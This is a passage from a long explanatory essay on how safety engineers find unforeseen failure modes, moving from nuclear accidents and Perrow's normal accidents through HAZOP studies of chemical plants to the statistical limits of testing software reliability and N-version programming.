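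Rasmussen's team was too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumed that if any fuel melted, nearly the whole core would melt and eventually break out of the containment. The team's estimate made a core melt within the first several hundred reactor-years unlikely but not impossible, and later melts, including those at Fukushima, are a better test of that estimate.

### In what sense the accident was unknown

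Rasmussen's team had identified the general type of accident, concluding that transients, small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators gave these subjects enough priority. The regulators still focused mostly on large pipe breaks, a habit left over from the maximum credible accident.

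Some engineers also knew about the particular failure, so in Aven's terms it was known to someone but not to the people who needed to know. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. As at Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level rose and the operators cut the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at 9 per cent of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators realised that the valve was open and closed off the leak. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox saw the danger and urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

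A fault tree with a box marked "operator switches off emergency cooling" would have covered the Three Mile Island accident, but the probability of that event would have been hard to estimate. If operators make such mistakes at random, the probability may be small. However, the crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island made the same mistake because they had similar training and instruments that misled them in the same way. That is closer to a design fault than to a random failure. Once the valve stuck, the error was likely, and another operator with the same training would probably not have prevented it. Lewis and colleagues had listed the neglect of human adaptability as a reason why WASH-1400 might overestimate the risk, since the Browns Ferry crew had improvised well during the fire. Three Mile Island showed that operators could also make an accident worse.

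In 1982 the NRC published the first systematic search of the records for events that could have developed into severe core damage. The analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 of these precursors, 52 of them significant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Not all of the events would have been new to Rasmussen's team, but their number weakens the argument that early signs of missing sequences would have attracted notice by 1978.

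The NRC continued to use risk assessment. Its later study, NUREG-1150, stated that the frequency of core damage could not be calculated with certainty and therefore gave a range of values with probabilities attached. In June 1989 the NRC set up a committee of international experts to review the study. The range of values and the outside review met two of the reviewers' main complaints about WASH-1400, but not their doubts about completeness.

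### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better analysis would not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies combine two properties that make serious accidents inevitable in the long run. He called these accidents "normal" because he considered them inevitable, even if they were rare.

Perrow argued that two properties together make a system prone to accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. For example, a rising water level can indicate a leak. The second, tight coupling, means that one event leads to the next with little slack or delay, so operators have no time to work out what is happening. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread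 before anyone can stop them. Perrow saw Three Mile Island as this kind of accident. He also warned that adding safety devices could backfire, because each one makes the system more complicated and may encourage people to take more risks.

Counting possible combinations makes his claim about complexity more concrete. A plant with 10,000 components has

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2} \approx 50 \text{ million pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{10{,}000}{3} \approx 170 \text{ billion triples}$$

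An engineer who spent one minute on each pair, day and night, would finish in 95 years. The triples would take about 317,000 years.

Most of these combinations are harmless. Engineers don't need to study the joint failure of a cooling pump and a canteen lamp, for example. Lewis and colleagues had similarly argued that a reactor's logic has billions of possible paths, and that every method of analysis is a way of picking out a manageable number of important ones. But to discard a pair, an engineer has to know that the two parts cannot affect each other, and in Perrow's complex systems nobody fully knows which parts can interact.

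Designers can reduce the number of combinations by dividing the components into groups that cannot affect one another. If the 10,000 components are divided into 100 groups of 100, only 495,000 pairs and 16 million triples remain within the groups. The original count therefore does not show that accidents are inevitable in every large system. But the reduction depends on keeping the groups separate, and a shared power supply or a fire can undo that separation.

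Perrow's evidence for particular industries is weaker. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that he classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If so, the accident record is not independent support for his theory.

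### Organisations that rarely fail

A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took the opposite approach. They looked for organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, and tried to find out how those organisations did it.

The most striking case was the aircraft carrier. Crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck, among fuel and weapons, and many of the sailors are young and soon move on to other jobs. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. Another example was US air traffic control, where controllers handled enormous numbers of flights and hardly ever let two aircraft collide.

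The researchers concluded from such cases that people in these organisations have great technical expertise, put safety first, pay attention to small problems and learn from mistakes. In a crisis, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Such organisations can also deal with failures nobody has listed, since a sailor who sees something odd on the deck can stop the landing without knowing what has gone wrong.

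Leveson and colleagues doubt that the lesson carries over to other organisations. The researchers chose organisations for their good records and did not check whether less successful ones had the same habits. They also observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could easily cancel flying in bad weather. A sailor who calls off a landing nearly always makes things safer, but at Three Mile Island it was not obvious which action was safe. Air traffic control is also loosely coupled, because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. Its record is therefore good evidence for loose coupling, but it does not show that an organisation can safely run the kind of system that worried Perrow.

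Leveson and colleagues call SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme to prevent submarines from flooding, "astoundingly successful". In the programme's first 45 years, the Navy lost no submarine to a failure of hull integrity. SUBSAFE concentrates on this one danger, and it seldom has to weigh safety against anything else, because a flooded submarine is useless for any mission.

### Sagan and nuclear weapons

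The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. That history seemed to favour the Berkeley group, because the armed forces had money, discipline, many layers of backup and every reason to be careful, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. Sagan went through the records to see how close any weapon had come to an accidental detonation.

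In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead set off the alarm that ordered fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no practice alerts, so they believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

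Another case involved a backup that was meant to prevent false alarms but created a new way of causing one. The US kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. On 21 January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion there would have destroyed the radar and silenced the bomber at the same moment, as commanders expected a Soviet attack to do.

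Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Leveson and colleagues think the same incidents may show either how lucky the country was or how well its defences worked. Both readings can be partly right. Luck seems to have mattered at Volk Field, where someone discovered the mistake just in time to stop the fighters, which no planned safeguard had done. At Thule, the weapons' own safety features may well have prevented a nuclear explosion, which suggests good design. But Sagan's cases are strong evidence that care and backups had not kept the list of failure modes complete. Nobody had planned for the bear, and the planners at Thule had apparently not considered what their own bomber could do to the radar.

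### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers knew they would. The software was required to treat these signals as evidence of landing, so it shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, so an analyst who asked how each part could fail might never have found this accident.

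Conversely, a chemical plant that keeps shutting down is unreliable but may be safe. Leveson and colleagues argue that backups help against random part failures but are among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. It is usually better to remove the danger, for instance by using a harmless material, or to simplify the system.

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers write down the conditions that must always hold, such as "the fuel stays under water", and identify what keeps each one true, which may be a valve, a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator. Each controller acts on a model of the system, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island acted reasonably given their mistaken beliefs that the valve had closed and that the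 reactor had plenty of water.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis based on this idea. The analysts draw the controllers, the commands they give and the information they receive. They then ask of each command how it could be dangerous. For the command to run the emergency cooling pumps, the answers might look like this:

| How a command can be dangerous | Emergency cooling pumps |
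|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when needed | Operators do not start the pumps during a leak |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | Operators run the pumps when the system is already full, and overpressurise it |
| It comes too early or too late | Operators start the pumps after the fuel has begun to melt |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Operators cut the flow while coolant is still escaping |

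The last row describes the mistake at Three Mile Island. The analysts would next ask why trained operators might make it, which would lead them to the pressuriser gauge, the indicator light and the training manual. None of these had to break for the accident to happen. This example is easy with hindsight, but analysts can ask the same questions without knowing the answer, and doing so draws their attention to mistakes that a list of broken parts would leave out.

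STPA does not produce a failure rate, so a regulator cannot use it alone to check a numerical limit. It also does not guarantee completeness, because analysts can examine only the controllers and commands they have put in the diagram. Leveson and colleagues report using STAMP on systems including the Space Shuttle programme, missile defence and hospital surgery. They found gaps in NASA's plans for reorganising safety decisions, for example, but they do not compare accident rates between organisations that adopted the approach and similar ones that did not.

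## Chemical plants since 1963: hazard studies and what they miss

Chemical engineers used standard questions to examine pipes and tanks long before Leveson used them to examine commands. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, laid the basis for the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in 1963, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). ICI and an industry association published the first guide in 1977. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, calls HAZOP probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industry.

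### One pipe

A HAZOP team works through the drawings of a plant one section at a time. It states what the section is meant to do, then combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. Each combination describes a possible deviation from the intended operation. The team looks for its causes and consequences, checks the existing protection and suggests a remedy if the protection seems too weak. A University of Idaho textbook describes the aim as stimulating the participants' imagination.

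Suppose a pump feeds chemical A through a pipe into a reactor that already holds chemical B. The two give off heat when they react, so the pump adds A slowly enough for the cooling system to keep up.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump stops | The reaction stops, and operators may later add A too fast to catch up | Low-flow alarm and a limit on the feed rate |
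| More flow | A control valve sticks open | The reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it | Automatic cut-off at high temperature |
| Reverse flow | Pressure in the reactor rises above pressure in the pipe | B flows back into the storage tank and reacts with A there | Non-return valve |
| Flow of something other than A | A driver unloads the wrong chemical into the tank | An unplanned reaction | Test of each delivery before unloading |

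Reverse flow is easy to forget because pipes are designed to carry liquid the other way. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) reports that a HAZOP on a planned Danish plant led its designers to add non-return valves to the reactor's feed lines.

The guide words in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) cover the ways flow through a pipe can go wrong, but the team still has to think of the causes and know enough chemistry to predict the consequences. Suokas's 1985 doctoral thesis, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared HAZOP results with parallel analyses, other methods and actual accidents. He found obvious gaps and attributed them partly to the search procedure, which resembles a rule of thumb more than an algorithm.

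### Flixborough

The Nypro works at Flixborough in eastern England made a raw material for nylon by passing cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row. In March 1974 the staff found a long crack in the fifth reactor. They removed that reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe.

The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe between them had a bend in it. A flexible bellows connected it at each end. Pressure inside such a pipe tends to twist it out of line, but nobody calculated the force. The only drawing was a full-size chalk outline on the workshop floor, and the post of works engineer was vacant. According to the official inquiry, the pipe gave way on 1 June, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. Some engineers have since argued that another pipe failed first.

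Many mechanical engineers could have predicted the problem, so it is one of Aven's events that were known to someone but not to the people doing the work. It also shows a limit of defining an unknown failure mode as one missing from the list when the system enters service. Even a perfect list on the day the plant opened would have left out the temporary pipe, which did not yet exist. Chemical companies now commonly review each modification before making it, a practice called management of change.

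A HAZOP on the bypass might still have missed the danger, because questions about flow and temperature do not naturally lead engineers to ask whether a pipe will bend. Taylor and colleagues excluded the strength of vessels and steelwork from their study on the grounds that normal design procedure already covered it, but nobody followed that procedure at Flixborough.

### Measuring completeness

To measure how many hazards each method finds, Taylor and colleagues studied a small unit that a Danish company, Grindsted Products, was building to distil methanol out of a product mixture. The HAZOP took about 15 person-hours of meetings and led to 12 design changes. The team then went through the operating procedure and asked what would happen if the operator did each step too early, too late, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object or not at all. This "action error analysis" took another 45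 person-hours and led to 23 changes.

It found so much partly because the operating procedures had not been available for the HAZOP. A HAZOP usually compares the plant with its normal state, but a batch plant has a different normal state at every step. A valve that should be open at step 6 may be dangerous if it stays open at step 7.

A 20-minute check against a list of causes from some 2,000 past accidents then turned up one more hazard. In all, the team identified about 200 significant hazards from diagrams. Checks on the finished plant revealed about 20 others, so the desk studies had found roughly 90 per cent.

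This percentage depends on the assumption that no hazards remained after start-up. Taylor and colleagues stated this assumption and called their work a "Half Term Report", since only several years of operation would show how safe the unit was. If operators had later discovered another 20 hazards, the figure would have dropped to about 83 per cent.

The problems found at start-up had escaped in different ways:

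- A slow-forming scum prevented operators from filling the waste drums in one go. Taylor and colleagues doubted that any analysis could have predicted it.
- The team had foreseen that the product could freeze and block a condenser, but had not considered this serious. The cooling water was sometimes colder than expected, and blockages were more frequent than the team had thought.
- A single fault in the control computer's output could open the valve at the bottom of the still and release boiling methanol. The team had noticed this danger months earlier, but the note assigning the work was ambiguous and the designers had solved only part of the problem.

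The last case is the most worrying, because the hazard was on the list and still reached the finished plant. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse each remedy again after adopting it.

The result of a HAZOP also depends on how the team conducts it. The same researchers had earlier analysed a design with some of the same equipment and recorded 9 possible disturbances. When they repeated the analysis with a printed list of common causes, they recorded 19. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but Taylor and colleagues thought the list helped most towards the end of long meetings, when patience and imagination ran low.

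Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, started from accidents instead. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, and judged which of the contributing causes each of four methods would have identified. The methods were HAZOP, action error analysis, FMEA and a checklist method for management failures. Overall, the methods would have found 55 per cent of the causes:

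| Type of cause | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The operators at Three Mile Island had misdiagnosed the state of their reactor.

These results are compatible with the Danish figure of 90 per cent because the two studies measured different things. Engineers usually deal with the hazards they find, so the accidents that still happen come disproportionately from the ones they missed. A study that starts from accidents will therefore make the methods look less complete than one that counts every hazard in a design. However, Suokas and Pyy may have overestimated what the methods would find, because they had to judge an imaginary analysis when they already knew the cause of the accident. Rouhiainen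 (1993), in *Importance of the quality management of safety analysis*, avoided this problem by checking four real analyses against operating experience, and also found recurring weaknesses in how people had carried them out.

A consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute, is more optimistic about HAZOP itself. It describes a comparison in which two teams each missed only 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. This is weak evidence of how many scenarios both teams missed. The figure would be about one in 400 if their oversights were independent, but teams with similar training, using the same guide words and drawings, tend to overlook the same things. The consultancy considers a different gap far more important. It reports that over 80 per cent of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited did not properly cover start-up, shutdown and other periods when the plant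 is not running steadily.

Companies can also repeat a hazard study. ExxonMobil does so partly to incorporate new safety lessons, according to Kenny's *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* (2019). An Indonesian study of oil and gas facilities, *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025), found that teams identified existing safeguards better in later reviews. This helps, but a team can list every safeguard on a plant and still overlook a hazard that has none.

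### Layers of protection

After a team finds a dangerous upset, engineers must decide how much protection the plant needs against it. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often the upset will happen and multiply that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it.

Suppose that pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once in ten years. The control system fails to correct it one time in 10. A shutdown system, which should then stop the feed, fails one time in 100, and so does a relief valve, which should let the pressure out. The expected frequency of an accident is

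$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001 \text{ per year}$$

or one in a million years. No single part of this plant is anywhere near that reliable. The result comes from multiplying modest figures that engineers can check by testing each safeguard, and it is correct only if the safeguards fail independently.

Now suppose the control and shutdown systems read the same pressure sensor, and that a bad reading causes half of the control system's failures. In those cases the shutdown system also does nothing, and only the relief valve is left:

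$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.00005 \text{ per year}$$

The plant can now expect an accident about once in 20,000 years, 50 times as often as before.

Engineers also use the calculation in reverse. If the company wants no more than one accident in a million years, and the other safeguards alone would allow one in 10,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 100. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission classify such requirements by safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 to those in the process industry.

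| Level | Failure probability per demand, for systems seldom needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for systems in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

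The shutdown system in the example is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The top band for continuous use ends at a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, the same figure used in aviation. Engineers can support a reliability figure for a valve by testing many valves, but it is much harder to support one for the software inside a shutdown system.

The level applies to a particular safeguard against a particular upset. If the HAZOP team missed an upset, nobody calculated how much protection it needed. An existing safeguard may still stop it, since a relief valve opens under excess pressure whatever the cause. But engineers size the valve for the upsets they have listed, and an upset that raises the pressure faster can overwhelm it.

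### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the US company Union Carbide. The tank held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. The liquid boiled, and the gas escaped over the city. The state government later confirmed 3,787 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide said the water got in through sabotage, while others blamed careless washing of nearby pipes.

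The company knew about this reaction and had built several safeguards against it. A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold enough to slow the reaction, but managers had shut it off months earlier. A scrubber should have neutralised escaping gas with caustic soda, but it was on standby. A flare should have burned whatever passed the scrubber, but workers had removed a corroded section of the pipe leading to it. Even if they had been working, the scrubber and flare were probably too small for such a large release.

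If each of the three had been out of action 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would have been out together for about 30 seconds a year. At Bhopal they were out together for weeks, because the plant was losing money, had stopped making the chemical and was saving on maintenance. One set of management decisions had disabled several supposedly independent layers. This was a common-cause failure, but a fault tree that covered only shared equipment, such as pumps and cables, would not have revealed it.

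So the reaction was not an unknown failure mode in any sense. The simultaneous loss of the safeguards is closer to Aven's category of events that analysts know about but consider too improbable to matter, although by December it was no longer improbable. Anyone who checked the plant against a list of its safeguards could have seen that three were not working.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

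Engineers who analyse the same plant with the same information can disagree widely about its risk. In a European project called ASSURANCE, seven teams separately analysed an ammonia storage facility. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes the facility's refrigerated and pressurised tanks and its equipment for importing ammonia. An earlier exercise used another ammonia store. One of its teams combined nuclear safety specialists with staff from the chemical company Solvay, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

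*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared the seven ASSURANCE analyses. The teams gave very different frequencies for the same accidents and also differed on the consequences. The teams that used probabilities still largely agreed on which accidents mattered most. In 1979 the NRC had likewise trusted the Reactor Safety Study more for its rankings than for its overall estimate.

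Agreement between teams is weaker evidence that they found every possible accident than that they ranked the accidents correctly, because the comparison could not include an accident that none of the seven teams thought of.

### Reactive chemicals

A reactive accident happens when chemicals combine or break down and produce heat or gas faster than the plant can handle. The raw materials may be safe separately, so a list of dangerous substances will not reveal the hazard. A site with 100 substances has 4,950 pairs to consider. Taylor and colleagues drew up a table of possible reactions for the Grindsted plant and tested the main one in a laboratory. They found that if certain safeguards failed, the pressure could rise higher than anyone had thought.

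In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, published a study that counted 167 serious accidents in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001. Together they killed 108 people. The true number of accidents was probably higher, because the Board's sources were incomplete. More than half of the accidents involved chemicals that the federal process safety rules did not cover. Yet in about 90 per cent of the cases, the published literature already described the hazardous reaction. In most cases, then, the people who ran the plant did not know about a hazard that a search of the literature could have revealed.

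T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, had such a gap in its knowledge. It made a petrol additive by heating sodium metal with other chemicals in a solvent called diglyme. On 19 December 2007 the cooling system, which had no backup, failed during the 175th batch. The mixture became hot enough for the sodium to react with the solvent itself, which released far more energy than the intended reaction. The reactor burst, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32.

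The Board concluded that T2's owners had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction. A consultant had pointed out the need for a HAZOP, but the Board found no evidence that the company did one. A team applying the guide word "no" to the cooling water pipe would almost certainly have listed the loss of cooling. It might not have discovered the second reaction, because that required heating a sample and measuring what happened. The Board's investigators did this after the accident with standard laboratory equipment.

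The 174 earlier batches had given T2 little protection against this mistake because, as long as the cooling worked, the mixture never became hot enough for the second reaction to start. The vessel's relief device had almost no chance of protecting it from this reaction, although a protection analysis based on typical failure rates might have credited the device with stopping 99 upsets in 100.

### US rules in 2026

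Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has required companies with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to run accident-prevention programmes. It strengthened the rules in 2017, removed many of the additions in 2019 and restored much of what it had removed in 2024, as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* recounts. On 24 February 2026 it proposed to cancel or weaken most of the 2024 requirements, and took written comments until 10 April.

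Under the 2024 rule, oil refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most strictly regulated processes must study safer technologies, and some must also adopt at least one practicable measure. The EPA now proposes to require the study only for new processes because it believes such studies work best during design, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The Danish experience supports part of this argument. One improvement at Grindsted took less than a minute with a pencil and eraser, and many of the others would have been uneconomic once the plant existed. But existing plants also change, as Flixborough did when its owners fitted the bypass.

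The 2024 rule also requires an outside audit after a reportable accident, or when the authorities order one. The proposal would withdraw this requirement or limit it to sites with two reportable accidents in five years. The EPA argues that the older rules were working because reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. The main additions of 2017 and 2024 had not taken effect by then, so they cannot have caused the decline. However, the annual totals consist mostly of smaller accidents, so they are poor evidence about disasters that happen once in decades. Even the 2024 rule does not normally require an outside audit at a site without a reportable accident, though the site may have a hazard like the one at T2 that nobody has tested for.

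The main 2024 requirements take effect on 10 May 2027 unless a final rule changes them. They include outside audits, backup power for equipment that detects leaks, and investigations into the root causes of accidents.

In 2025 the White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board by the end of September 2026, although Congress decides its funding. The EPA and the workplace safety regulator can also investigate accidents, but they look mainly for violations of their own rules, and the Board's 2002 study found that most reactive accidents fell outside those rules.

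## Software since 1986: the limits of testing

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The exceptions are programs so small that engineers can test every input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) estimates that a 32-core computer could test every input within a day for a program that reads three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, which have about 134 million combinations. A flight control program reads far more data, at least ten times a second, and its response may also depend on earlier inputs. Engineers can therefore test only a sample, and the size of the sample limits how low a failure rate they can claim.

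Software can be given a failure rate, even though its design faults are not random, because nobody knows when the conditions that trigger them will arise. If each input has a small, constant probability $p$ of triggering a fault, and the program receives $K$ inputs an hour, it fails about $Kp$ times per hour.

### Three billion hours

Suppose a program runs for $T$ hours without failing. If its failure rate is a constant $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is the value that would give the clean run only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

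$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

A test of 1,000 hours without a failure therefore supports a claim of at most one failure in about 333 hours. To support aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, the test must last 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years with a single copy. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table that gives the same figure for the strictest level of the standard IEC 61508. For 99 per cent confidence, the test must last 4.6 billion hours. If the program fails and engineers repair it, they have a new program and must normally start counting again.

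Even service experience may not be enough. The airliner fleet in the earlier example flies 90 million hours in 30 years. If its software never failed in all that time, the record would support a limit of about one failure in 30 million hours, which is 33 times weaker than one in a billion hours.

The software may still be good. A perfect program and one that fails on average once every 100,000 hours would both probably pass a 1,000-hour test.

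### Ten thousand copies

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long such tests would take in practice. They assumed a computer system that may fail on at most one in a billion flights of ten hours each. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait:

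| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure is also weak evidence about the failure rate. To distinguish the system reliably from one that fails ten times as often, Butler and Finelli would wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

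Running the tests faster than real time helps if the program rarely receives input in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day in service would need about 16 months of testing to reach the first expected failure, and one that receives an input every hour would need 32 years. A flight control program receives at least ten inputs a second, so it would still need over a million years. Programs with fewer inputs tend to do more work on each, so a tenth of a second is optimistic for them. Testers must also check every answer, which often takes longer than running the program.

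### Removing bugs one at a time

Engineers repair the faults their tests reveal. A reliability growth model uses the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the repaired program is and how quickly it is improving. If the trend is regular enough, engineers might hope to predict a very low failure rate without waiting to observe it.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One of them improved as follows:

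| Bugs removed | Failure probability per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0026 |
| 4 | 0.0021 |
| 5 | 0.0012 |
| 6 | 0.00077 |

A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures shows them falling by a factor of about four with each repair. The program in the example handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so its failure probability must be below about three in a million billion per input. According to the fitted line, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level. The 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs, so finding it by testing at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years.

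For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, and only one of the estimates was below 150,000. All the estimates assume that a trend fitted to a few bugs continues unchanged until the program is billions of times more reliable.

Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. The paper also cites a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

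A repair can introduce a new fault, though most growth models assume that it does not. In some large systems, the next repair eventually became as likely to make the program worse as better.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming applies redundancy to software. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the computer runs them side by side and uses the majority answer.

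If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is

$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

At one input per second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the three versions don't fail independently, they could fail together as often as about once in 100 hours, or never. The claim of very high reliability therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that they fail independently.

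Nancy Leveson, who later developed STAMP, and John Knight tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed faults that the programs shared.

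They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about seven inputs in 10,000. But on some inputs, eight of the 27 failed together. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and other researchers later found the same in their own experiments.

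Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set, and critics disputed how far it applied elsewhere. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages, and 21 of these failed the acceptance test. Shape of Code gives the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed:

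| Programs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students', but their failures coincided far more often than would be expected if they were independent. The counts are nearly the same in all three languages, so the shared mistakes probably had more to do with the problem or its specification than with the language.

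Programmers can make the same mistake without copying each other. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem they had found hardest, and got surprisingly similar answers. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others, and this alone is enough to make failures coincide. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, but all the failures occur among the hardest 1 per cent of inputs. On those inputs, each program fails one time in ten. Even if the programs fail independently there, they will fail together on

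$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

of all inputs, which is 100 times more often than the one in a million that an engineer would get by multiplying their overall failure probabilities.

Testers cannot solve this by checking for independence first. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then about a thousand times more frequent than they would be if the versions failed independently, but testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see none.

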